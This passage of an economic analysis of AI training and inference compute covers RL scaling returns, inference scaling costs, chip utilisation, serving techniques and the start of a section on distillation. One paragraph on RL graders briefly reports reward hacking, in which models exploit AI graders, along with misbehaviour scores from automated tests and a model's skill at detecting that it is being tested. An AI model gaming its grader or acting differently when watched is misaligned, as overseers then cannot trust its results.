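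A larger base model helps even more. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that a much larger mixture-of-experts model in the same study matched the 8-billion-parameter model with one sixth of the RL compute, and then surpassed it. Pretraining and RL are partly complements in this sense, so a developer that stops improving its base model misses further gains from pretraining and also gets less from each dollar of RL.

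It is hard to tell from a curve how close performance is to its ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears only beyond the amount of compute used in most training runs. Before then, a formula with no ceiling, in which performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, fits almost as well as one with a ceiling. Both formulas explain more than 99% of the variation on average, but their forecasts are highly reliable only up to about twice the compute used for the fit. The forecasts are less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

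### The rising price of further gains

Ord expects RL to become too expensive to scale further before it reaches any ceiling in ability. He starts from a chart OpenAI published with o1, in which multiplying RL compute by 100 raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

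Such increases were affordable only because RL started so small. The table follows Ord's reasoning, with the compute for pretraining set at 1.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the latest tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |

A tenfold increase in RL compute at first raises total training compute by 9%, but eventually multiplies it by more than five. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and that one more tenfold increase might mark the end of gains that add little to total compute. He roughly estimated that an improvement as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require a million times as much RL compute.

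Ord suggests a reason for the poor returns in his other essay. In pretraining, a model learns from every token, perhaps 3 bits of information late in the process. In RL, a model may write 10,000 tokens and then receive a single score of right or wrong, which carries at most 1 bit. For tasks that take a million tokens, RL provides about three million times less information per token than pretraining. The score carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time, and at a success rate of 1% it carries just 0.08 bits on average.

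This argument sets an upper limit on what a model can learn, and Ord acknowledges that the practical effect could be much smaller. Partial credit carries more information than a pass or fail, and one bit about an important task may matter more than thousands of bits about the wording of an obscure web page. Ord's argument about the slope also requires the disadvantage to grow, because a constant disadvantage would increase the compute needed for every gain by the same factor and so would not explain diminishing returns. The disadvantage does grow as developers move on to longer tasks.

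Ord thinks the lack of information may limit the breadth of a model's abilities more than their depth. RL produced a program that played Go far better than any human but could not play noughts and crosses. If he is right, a developer that relies on RL would improve the skills it trains for but few others. Scores on mathematics and coding tests could then overstate general progress.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the 10,000-fold estimate. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the o1 chart, so Ord had to read the slopes off a few unlabelled points. Better methods can also change the slope. ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as the curve for GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1, although this was measured at far smaller scales than o1 or o3. Epoch AI expects that OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL while it was still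 a small part of the cost, and that better and more varied tasks have since improved the returns.

Developments in 2026 favour Epoch AI on this point. Ord estimates that pretraining a leading model takes around 10^25 FLOP. Most of the year's Claude models stayed below 10^26 FLOP in total, so their RL used at most about ten times that much compute, yet they improved far beyond o3. Better base models explain part of this improvement, but the gains made at nearly constant loss must have come mostly from better methods and tasks, rather than from the enormous increases in RL compute that Ord's slope would require.

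### How long the gains could last

With a fixed stock of chips, a developer could move all its pretraining compute to RL. If the two had equal shares before, RL compute would double. Ord's slope implies that this would add about 5 percentage points on AIME in the middle of the range, and the developer can do it only once. Further gains would have to come from more efficient RL, better tasks, or compute now used to serve customers and run experiments.

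Ivanov's 18-month record of progress at constant base-model quality is the longest there is. It suggests that RL and related training could sustain useful gains for another year or two, at somewhat less than half the recent pace if compute is also frozen. Predicting further ahead would be guesswork. Frontier developers have not tested this, because they never stopped improving their base models, as the fall in loss that Cotra and Denain analysed shows.

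The supply of tasks could become the limit before compute does. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained models on between 8 and 2,048 problems. In mathematics, a small Qwen model already specialised in the subject kept improving for 330 updates on just 8 problems, while Llama models levelled off quickly unless they had many more. In science, where the Qwen model had no specialised pretraining, it levelled off sooner, after which larger problem sets clearly helped. A developer with a weak base model therefore has to buy or build more tasks.

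Training on longer tasks also costs more. Suppose a developer has 50,000 tasks, makes 16 attempts at each, and pays $1 per million tokens of output. One pass through the tasks costs $8,000 if each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, and $800,000 if each takes a million. If experts charge $200 to write and check each task, creating the set costs another $10 million. These prices are invented, but they show that creating the tasks can cost more than the attempts until the developer has reused them many times.

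Every task also needs a grader that the model cannot exploit. *DAPO* uses a fixed rule because models often learn to exploit AI graders, a problem known as reward hacking. A rule works for an arithmetic problem with one right answer but not for a legal brief or a month of management work. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, each consisting of tasks and a way to score them. Kaplan warns that heavy training can amplify a mistake in even one of them, and some recent cases of model misbehaviour involved faulty environments.

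Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards small base models with very heavy RL. A shortage of capital might have the same effect. In Anthropic's automated tests, the misbehaviour score fell as base models got larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at detecting that it was being tested. If the pattern holds, a developer that saves on pretraining will have to spend more on checking its graders and models.

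Much of that spending would go on wages instead of chips. This helps a company that can pay its staff but cannot finance a data centre. It helps less if the company uses AI agents to write and check the tasks, since the agents also run on chips.

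## Does inference scaling save capital or move the bill?

A developer that cannot afford a larger training run can use inference scaling to get better results, but it pays for the extra compute on every answer. Whether this saves money depends on how many answers people ask for.

### Three ways to spend more on an answer

The simplest way to use more compute at inference is longer reasoning. The model writes out intermediate steps, looks for mistakes and revises its answer before giving a final version. Developers use RL to teach models to do this well, but revision can also make answers worse. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee et al., 2024) found that a model trained to revise its answers to mathematics questions turned about 38% of its correct answers into incorrect ones. Choosing among all the versions instead of always taking the last limited the damage.

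Another way is to have the model answer from scratch many times and select one of the answers. The selector can be a program that runs tests, a second model that scores the answers, or a vote for the most common one. The attempts can run at the same time on different chips, so the user doesn't wait longer. Snell and colleagues found that revisions alone worked best on easy questions, and a mix of revisions and fresh starts worked best on harder ones. Choosing the mix by difficulty gave better results than fresh starts alone, with as little as a quarter of the compute.

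Developers can also run a team of agents, in which one might plan a project while others carry out parts of it or check the results. Each agent has to read the instructions and any shared files, so developers pay for much of the same reading several times. The parts also have to fit together. If a project has ten parts and each is right 95% of the time, the whole is right only about 60% of the time unless somebody catches the errors.

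*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared well-known inference-scaling methods on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters, generating over 30 billion tokens in total. The best method depended on the model, the difficulty of the problem and the compute budget. With the best method for each budget, results kept improving as compute grew.

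### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails. With p = 0.05 and k = 50, it is about 8%, so the chance of at least one success is about 92%. A model that fails 19 times out of 20 can therefore produce a correct answer to most problems, at 50 times the cost of a single attempt.

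But somebody still has to find a correct answer among the 50. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones. On average, it will accept 2.5 correct answers and 4.75 wrong ones, so a user who picks one at random will be right about a third of the time. More attempts don't help, because they add correct and wrong answers in the same proportion.

The attempts are also seldom independent, because they all come from one model with the same knowledge gaps. If the first 20 attempts fail, the problem is probably hard for this model, and the next 20 will probably fail too. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that putting a model's average success rate into the formula therefore gives too high a result. For example, a model might solve half of all problems 10% of the time and never solve the other half. Its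 average success rate is 5%, but even unlimited attempts would solve only half the problems.

| Attempts | Every problem at 5%, perfect checker | Half at 10% and half at 0%, perfect checker | Every problem at 5%, checker accepts 10% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% | 34% |
| 200 | nearly 100% | 50% | 34% |

Formal proofs and programs with thorough tests have nearly perfect checkers, but legal advice and business plans do not. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a mathematical analysis, concludes that extra attempts are a better use of compute than extra training if the scoring model is good and the task is easy enough. The advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

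### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson made an early estimate of how much inference compute can replace training compute, and vice versa. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that a single technique can save roughly a factor of ten in compute. A tenfold saving in training requires somewhat more than ten times as much inference, or the reverse. Villalobos and Atkinson expected a much wider range for tasks whose solutions are easy to check, where a developer might use a million times more inference to save a factor of 1,000 in training. They thought few economically important tasks were of this kind.

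Snell and colleagues compared the two uses of compute directly. They asked whether a developer with a fixed total budget should train a model with about 14 times as many parameters, or keep the smaller model and give it more inference. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of text, and inference takes about 2. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can use this many times its normal inference before the total costs are equal:

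M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

R is the number of tokens the model will write over its lifetime divided by the number it was trained on. The more people use the model, the smaller the savings from training are per token it writes.

| R | Inference the smaller model can use per answer, with M = 14 |
|---|---|
| 0.16 (light use) | 258 times normal |
| 0.79 | 63 times normal |
| 22 (heavy use) | 16 times normal |

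The smaller model generally did better on easy and medium questions under light use, while the larger model was usually better on the hardest questions or under heavy use. Extra inference brought only small gains on hard problems with every method tested.

Companies that expect heavy use of a model have a reason to do the opposite and use more compute in training so that they need less to run it. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) considers a developer that plans to train a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to handle 2 trillion tokens. The developer could instead train a 7-billion-parameter model on enough extra text to make it equally good. Training would take more compute, but the total would fall by 17% because the smaller model needs less compute for each token.

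According to *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a mathematics test by making many attempts in a search guided by a separate scoring model. The result depended heavily on the scoring model, which also has to be trained.

Roberts and colleagues tested what kind of model a developer should train if it plans to use repeated attempts. They gave all models the same training compute and the same inference compute. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the best model trained by the Chinchilla rule had 455 million parameters, had enough inference compute for about two attempts, and solved 27% of the problems. A model with 37 million parameters, trained on far more text, had enough for about 27 attempts and solved 50%. The researchers counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a perfect checker,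 and none of their models had more than a billion parameters. Because both models used the same training compute, the result is about how to use a training budget and doesn't show that the developer could cut it.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives the most recent estimate for large models. To score 70% on a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens of inference, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. These token counts differ by a factor of 14, although Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold. The difference in compute is probably smaller, because models with less training tend to have fewer parameters and so use less compute per token. If the less-trained models were a third of the size, they would need about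 five times as much inference compute to make up for having a tenth of the training compute.

That is a good trade-off for a developer short of money, but the comparison is between different companies' models, which also differ in age and training methods. It also covers only one test, which has short, definite answers.

MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress, 16- to 60-fold a year, counts only the compute used in training. If a newer model matches an older one partly by reasoning for longer, some of the apparent saving is a cost that has moved to users' bills.

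### Where more inference stops helping

Ruiloba Portilla found that in every period studied, scores levelled off as models used more tokens. In most periods, the model that used the most tokens did not get the highest score. But on most tests, newer models could use more tokens than older ones before their scores stopped improving. Epoch AI similarly writes that training and inference can replace each other only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

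The limit depends partly on training. On average, models trained with more compute scored higher at every inference budget. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b, and it benefited about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming. But the smaller model benefited more on a test of using software tools to help customers. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models have the greatest advantage on hard or long tasks.

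A follower can therefore use inference scaling to match an older capability, but it is unlikely to catch up with the leader this way, because the leader's stronger model often gains more from the same methods. Inference scaling can advance the frontier without another training run, but only until the best available model's gains level off.

### When the extra cost uses up the saving

Suppose a developer can choose between two models that give equally good answers. The cheaper one saves $90 million in training, but it has to reason for longer and costs one cent more per query. The saving is gone after

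$90,000,000 / $0.01 = 9 billion queries

How long that takes depends on how many people use the model. The table also shows how many extra chips the developer would need, assuming it spends the whole cent on renting H100s at $2 an hour, which buys 18 seconds of chip time.

| Queries per day | Time until the saving is gone | Extra H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 25 years | 210 |
| 10 million | about 2.5 years | 2,100 |
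| 100 million | 90 days | 21,000 |
| 1 billion | 9 days | 210,000 |

At the same rent, the $90 million would have paid for about 21,000 chips for 90 days. A specialised tool with a million queries a day would need 1% as many chips, and its developer would replace the model long before renting them used up the saving. A mass-market assistant with a billion queries a day would need ten times as many chips as the training run for as long as the model stayed in use. The true number would be higher, since the developer also needs enough chips for the busiest hours.

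The example leaves out what customers pay. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic had a gross margin of 40% in 2025, so customers paid about 1.7 cents for each cent it spent on inference. If they are willing to pay the same markup for the longer answers, the cheaper model is profitable at any volume. The extra inference costs then never use up the $90 million the developer saved, although the developer still needs the extra chips.

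### The cost of long agent runs

Agents that work for hours use far more inference than a chatbot answering a question. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord tried to work out whether agents were becoming more expensive relative to people. He started with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes in half its attempts. He divided the cost of such a task by its length to get an hourly rate, and used a METR chart to see how the rate changed as agents took on longer tasks.

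Each agent had a "sweet spot" where its hourly rate was lowest. These lowest rates ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Rates were much higher near the limit of what the agents could do. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks and failed half of them.

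Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that progress in time horizons came partly from unsustainable spending on inference. He warned that the OpenAI prices were estimates based on an older model and might be several times too high.

Ord's method probably exaggerates the cost for another reason. METR calculates the time horizon from tasks of many lengths, and a few successes on very long tasks can raise it, so the maximum budget has to be large enough for those tasks. Ord divides that budget by the much shorter time horizon. METR's records of individual runs suggest far lower costs. When GPT-5 succeeded at a task of one to two hours, the median cost was about $1.29. Across leading models, successful runs near the time horizon cost roughly 3% as much as human labour, with no upward trend. These figures may be somewhat too low, because agents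 may succeed more often on the cheaper tasks of a given length.

A low hourly cost can still lead to a large bill, because companies run many agents for long periods. Steinberger, who created the agent software OpenClaw, spent $1.3 million in one month on 100 agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. That is $13,000 per agent, or about $18 an hour if the agents ran nonstop. With optimisation, the bill could have been about $300,000, or $4 an hour per agent. Both rates are well below an engineer's wage, but few teams have the budget for 100 more engineers, even at those rates.

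AI labs' own use of inference is also growing quickly. OpenAI reported that in August 2026 a tenth of its research staff each used more than $7,000 of inference a day. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October that the researchers' spending on coding agents, at the prices customers pay, had been doubling about every month. No developer with a fixed number of chips could sustain that growth for long.

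### Who finances the chips

Inference scaling helps a developer that rents its chips and can't raise money for a large training run. It has to pay for a training run months before the model earns anything, and it loses the money if the model disappoints. It pays for inference as the model is used, so it can increase that spending as paying customers arrive. It can also charge more for better answers. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the versions of its models that used the most inference.

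Cloud companies still have to buy chips before anyone can rent them, and chipmakers have to build factories before that. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, announced in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on new capacity, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* If cloud companies can't finance new chips, developers compete for the existing ones, rental prices rise, and the extra cent per query may become two or three. Inference scaling moves spending from the developer's training budget to its customers and the cloud company, which needs capital to buy the chips.

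There were signs of such a shortage in 2026 despite record capital spending. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. The demand figure is rough because it combines large and small models, but even the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity that Li measured later that year is well below that rate.

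Long agent runs strain capacity because the model has to keep so much text in context. Epoch AI calculated that all of Nvidia's latest chips at the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with a large open model if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input, which long coding sessions can easily reach, the same chips could generate 500 million, or one fortieth as many. Techniques that reduce the resources needed for each token can recover some of this loss.

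A developer that uses longer reasoning to make up for a shortage of capital may also have less compute left to train its next model. In spring 2026, Anthropic limited customers' use at peak hours. It also scheduled its training around those hours to save money, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

One advantage of inference is that it does not need a giant data centre. Ord points out that companies can spread it over many sites, whereas large training runs benefit from having all their chips in one place. A developer could rent small amounts of capacity wherever it was available, which might let it use chips that would be of little help in training a frontier model, although it would still need just as many chips.

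If a developer with a fixed stock of chips uses 100 times as much inference on every answer, it can give only 1% as many answers. But it can choose which questions get the extra compute. Suppose it has enough chips to give 100 million ordinary answers a day. If it sets aside 1% of those chips, it can give 10,000 answers a day with 100 times the usual compute and still give 99 million ordinary ones. That could be enough for the hardest problems in mathematics, drug design or computer security, where one good answer may be worth thousands of dollars and there may be a reliable way to check it. To give all its users answers of that quality, the developer would need 100 times as many chips or a model that needed far less compute for each answer.

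## Getting more from chips already installed

A developer's chips rarely do as much work as they could. Some are idle when customer demand is low, some have broken down, and the rest spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. A developer that recovers some of this lost capacity gets more compute from its installed fleet, the chips it already owns or has under contract.

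### Where a fleet loses capacity

The losses multiply, so if 90% of a company's chips work, those chips are busy 80% of the time, and a busy chip reaches 40% of its peak, the fleet delivers only 29% of what it could in theory.

Training runs go on day and night, so they have few idle hours, but failures waste chip time. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B in 2024 on up to 16,384 H100 chips and reported a utilisation of 38–43%. Over 54 days, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, mostly from faulty hardware. All the chips work on the same calculation in step, so one failure halts the rest until engineers restart the run from its last saved copy. Meta still kept the run going more than 90% of the time.

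Serving customers leaves more capacity unused, because demand varies during the day and companies keep spare chips for the busiest hours. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports utilisation at the Chinese company Alibaba on machines that each served a single model. It averaged 13.3% for the least busy model examined and 33.9% for the busiest. These figures probably count any time a chip is active, so they are not directly comparable with Meta's.

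### Why answers wait on memory

A model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time. In both stages, the chip has to move the model's parameters from memory to its arithmetic units. Each transfer is used for thousands of tokens in prefill but only one token per user in decoding, so the arithmetic units are idle for most of decoding.

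Epoch AI worked through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. The rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so it needs about 0.87 milliseconds to read the parameters once, or 869 milliseconds for an answer of 1,000 tokens. This time is the same for one user or hundreds. Each user adds 0.5 milliseconds for reading the cache, and the arithmetic takes 1.5 milliseconds per user, including a prompt of 8,000 tokens. If the rack moves data and calculates at the same time, the slower of the two sets the pace:

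time for B users = max(869 + 0.5 × B, 1.5 × B) milliseconds

Serving many users in one pass is called batching, and the formula gives its benefit.

| Users served at once | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user | Time the arithmetic units are busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 | 16% |
| 300 | 294,000 | 980 | 44% |
| 869 | 667,000 | 770 | 100% |
| 2,000 | 667,000 | 330 | 100% |

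Increasing the rack's users from 100 to 869 raises its output sixfold. Beyond 869, extra users only slow down everyone's answers. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches this limit at about 130 users.

Real racks run slower than their peak specifications imply. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 benchmark runs and found that the arithmetic units reached about 65% of their peak speed and the memory about 30%. The memory figure also includes delays in moving data between chips. These corrections lowered its estimate for the rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. Benchmark speeds also require a steady supply of users, which a small developer may not have.

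The formula assumes that the rack starts on the next batch of prompts while it writes the current answers. If it did one job after the other, 869 users would take 2,172 milliseconds instead of 1,303, so overlapping the two jobs makes the rack about 1.7 times as fast. A company could instead use separate machines for prompts and answers. Long prompts then don't hold up other people's answers, and engineers can tune each group of machines for its own job. Xiang and colleagues gave six of their 16 test chips to prompts and ten to answers. Because the two arrangements address the same problem, a company can't expect to multiply their gains.

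### Less work for each token

Engineers can also reduce the work each token requires, for example by using lower precision, which means storing numbers in fewer bits. Halving the bits halves the data the chip has to move, and many AI chips can do about twice as many operations a second at half the precision. In the Kimi example, going from 8-bit to 4-bit parameters would raise output 1.9-fold with 100 users and 1.7-fold with 869. The gain is smaller with more users because their caches stay the same size. Too few bits make a model less accurate, so developers have to test each reduction.

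Caching saves the most computation when agents do the work, because an agent sends its instructions and history again with every request. Suppose a task takes 30 requests, the first is 10,000 tokens long, and each later one adds 2,000. Caching cuts the input the chips process from 1.17 million tokens to 68,000, or by 94%. New material has to go at the end, because a change near the start makes the saved results for everything after it unusable. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how the company designed its agent software around this rule.

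The saved results take up about 4.5 gigabytes of memory for a 128,000-token conversation with Kimi K2.6. Operators move them to cheaper memory or disks, according to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, but lose part of the benefit if the transfer is slow.

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If each proposal is right with probability a, independently of the others, and the draft model proposes k tokens at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is

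(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. If the small model drafts four tokens at a time and each has an 80% chance of being accepted, the large model produces about 3.4 tokens per pass on average. Epoch AI estimates that good systems triple decoding speed but raise total output only 1.6- to 2-fold, because the technique doesn't speed up processing of the prompt. It also relies on idle arithmetic units, so it helps less when large batches already keep them busy.

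Sparse attention reduces the work of processing long contexts. A model ordinarily compares each new token with every earlier one, but with sparse attention it compares the token with only a limited selection of them. When 100 Kimi users each have 128,000 tokens of context, their caches hold nearly as much data as the model's parameters. If each new token needed only a tenth of the cache, the rack would move about 545 gigabytes per step instead of 950 and decode 1.7 times as fast. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half when it released a model with sparse attention in September 2025, though prices are only a rough guide to costs.

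### Many models on shared chips

Companies that offer many models also lose capacity by keeping rarely used ones loaded in case someone requests them. At Alibaba's model marketplace, 94% of 779 models received only 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 chips.

An obvious remedy is to load a model when a request arrives and remove it when the answer is finished. Xiang and colleagues explain why this saves less than one might expect. If there are M models, each receives λ requests a second, and an answer takes T seconds, the average number of models in use at any moment is

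M × (1 − e^(−λT))

If the company serves 100 models, each model receives a request about every 27 seconds, and each answer takes 16.8 seconds, about 47 models are in use at once. The company would still need 47 chips to handle fewer than four requests a second.

Aegaeon lets several models share one chip. It pauses one model mid-answer after generating a few tokens, runs another, and returns to the first before its user notices a delay. In about half of cases, the next model is already in the chip's memory and the switch is almost instant. Otherwise it takes less than a second. In tests, one chip could serve up to seven models.

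Alibaba used Aegaeon, a system for sharing chips among models, to cut the number of chips serving 47 models from 1,192 to 213, a reduction of 82%. Average utilisation rose to 48.1%. But these models were mostly little used, averaging one request every 27 seconds. If Alibaba made the same saving on all the chips reserved for unpopular models, it would free about 15% of the fleet. A developer with a few popular models has much less to gain. Aegaeon's advantage over an older way of sharing chips disappeared when the researchers required very fast responses.

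### OpenAI's cheaper inference

A leading developer can still find large savings. The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* (June 2026) is the original source of a widely repeated claim that OpenAI had more than halved its inference costs through secret internal optimisations.

OpenAI's account, published a month later, explains only part of such a saving. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model rewrote kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips, and this and related work cut serving costs by 20%. A better draft model for speculative decoding made token generation more than 15% more efficient. A 20% cost cut is equivalent to 1.25 times as much output per chip, so the two gains multiply to about 1.44-fold at most, which would lower costs by 30%. To halve costs, OpenAI would have needed a further 1.4-fold gain. It says load balancing, which spreads requests so that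 some chips don't stand idle while others have a queue, reduced costs dramatically, but it gives no number.

The day after that account appeared, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced price cuts of 80% for Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, and 20% for Terra, a more capable one. The gains OpenAI quantified cannot explain the 80% cut. The company may have found larger savings for Luna or accepted a lower profit on it.

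### What the gains add up to

Suppose a company raises utilisation from 30% to 45%, doubles throughput with lower precision, and gains another 1.5-fold from larger batches. If the three gains are independent, total output rises by

1.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 4.5

The computing power of newly sold chips doubles about every nine months, so a 4.5-fold increase takes 9 × log₂(4.5), or about 20 months. The installed stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and at that rate the same increase takes about 19 months. The company could therefore stop buying chips for more than a year and a half and still increase its output as fast as the industry adds hardware.

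That is probably too optimistic, because the gains overlap. Larger batches are one of the main ways to raise utilisation, so the company may have counted one improvement twice. Lower precision may also give less than a doubling, as in the Kimi example.

| Assumption | Total gain | Equivalent growth in chip supply |
|---|---|---|
| All three gains multiply | 4.5-fold | 20 months |
| Larger batches are the reason utilisation rose | 3-fold | 14 months |
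| The same, and lower precision gives 1.7-fold | 2.6-fold | 12 months |

Utilisation can also fall when a chip's output rises. Engineers measure utilisation against a chip's peak throughput, which can double when the chip switches from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic. If the peak doubles but the chip produces only 1.7 times as many tokens, its utilisation falls. It is safer to compare tokens per chip before and after all the changes, at the same quality and speed.

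Most of these gains are also available only once. A company that has moved from 8 bits to 4 can't do so again, and going down to 2 may make the model worse. If its chips run at 45% utilisation, reaching 100% would produce only 2.2 times as much. Engineers will keep finding new techniques, as they did with sparse attention, but a company that already runs its chips well has less left to gain. Its competitors can use the same techniques and buy chips as well.

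### Why capacity for agents grew faster than compute

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that counts not only FLOP but also memory and communication between chips, which long agent runs depend on heavily. Using this index, Li estimated that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold, while compute grew 2.6-fold. The difference comes largely from newer chips, so it is weak evidence that better software is replacing hardware.

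Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives about a 1.8-fold gain in agent capacity per unit of compute. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, for example, has 20.7 terabytes of fast memory, compared with 13.4 for the GB200. A company that kept only its old chips would not get this improvement, however well it ran them.

Installed chips could also run more agents if the agents used a model that needs less compute. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on models that need less compute. For work that these lighter models can do well, switching to them may therefore save more compute than any of the serving techniques, though results on harder tasks would be weaker.

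### How long to keep old chips

A company that cannot afford new chips will want to keep its old ones running. The cost of electricity alone is rarely a reason to retire them. *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (2026) cites an October 2026 rental price of $4.59 an hour for Nvidia's H200, a 2024 chip, or $2.29 if the owner can take the capacity back at short notice. If the chip and its share of the server and cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, an hour of power costs about 11 cents.

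Keeping old chips makes less sense when a site can't get more power, because they use electricity that better chips could use. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks generate up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as its GB300 racks on agent tasks, at one thirty-fifth of the cost per token. Nvidia sells the racks and made these measurements itself, and "up to" describes the most favourable case. But outside testers also treat power as a main constraint. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, now ranks systems by how many agents they can run per megawatt.

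A company with money but limited electricity should replace old chips early. A company without money can't, but it may suffer when its competitors replace theirs. If the price of tokens fell 35-fold and chip rents fell with it, an H200 would earn 13 cents an hour, barely more than the cost of its electricity, and would be nearly worthless even though it still worked. A fall that large is unlikely while demand is growing faster than capacity.

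Old chips also break down. If 10% fail each year and the company can neither repair nor replace them, 73% remain after three years. Failures do the most damage in a large training run, where one faulty chip can stop thousands. Ageing chips are better used for serving customers or running small experiments, where a fault interrupts only a few machines.

The performance that a dollar of chip spending buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, a company that postpones a purchase for two years gets 2.2 times as much performance for its money. But the growth has been uneven. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to the next generation of chips.

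### Customers or research

A developer short of capital can use the capacity it recovers for research and training. Suppose it has 10,000 chips and uses 6,000 for research and training and 4,000 to serve customers, the same proportions as Anthropic's spending in 2025. If it triples the output of the chips that serve customers, it can handle the same demand with 1,333 of them. Moving the other 2,667 would increase its compute for research and training by 44%.

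Demand is unlikely to stay the same. If it keeps growing about tenfold a year, customers will use up a threefold gain in less than six months. After that, the company would have to turn customers away, raise its prices, or take chips from research. A company with access to capital could buy enough chips for both customers and research.

An AI company short of capital has a strong reason to use its chips to serve customers, because their payments may be the only money it can still raise. Without enough chips for customers, it may be unable to pay its rent and staff, but if it gives research too few, its next model will be worse and customers may leave anyway. It can ease this tradeoff by switching chips to research at night, when fewer people use its models, though this works less well if customers' agents also run overnight.

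Some of the same techniques also make research cheaper. Larger batches and speculative decoding can speed up RL, because the model has to generate attempts at tasks. Neither speeds up pretraining, where the model processes existing text instead of generating its own. A company that has learned to serve models to customers very efficiently could therefore do more RL with its existing chips, but might still be unable to afford a better base model.

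## Do distilled models depend on frontier teachers?

A developer that cannot afford a large base model or a long RL run can use distillation, which means training a cheaper student model on the output of a stronger teacher. If another company built the teacher, the developer avoids much of the cost of finding out how to do what the teacher does. How far distillation can replace capital depends on how much a student can learn and on whether somebody keeps paying for better teachers.

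### Copying probabilities and copying text

In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word. Training reduces this loss:

loss = −Σ p(w) × ln q(w)

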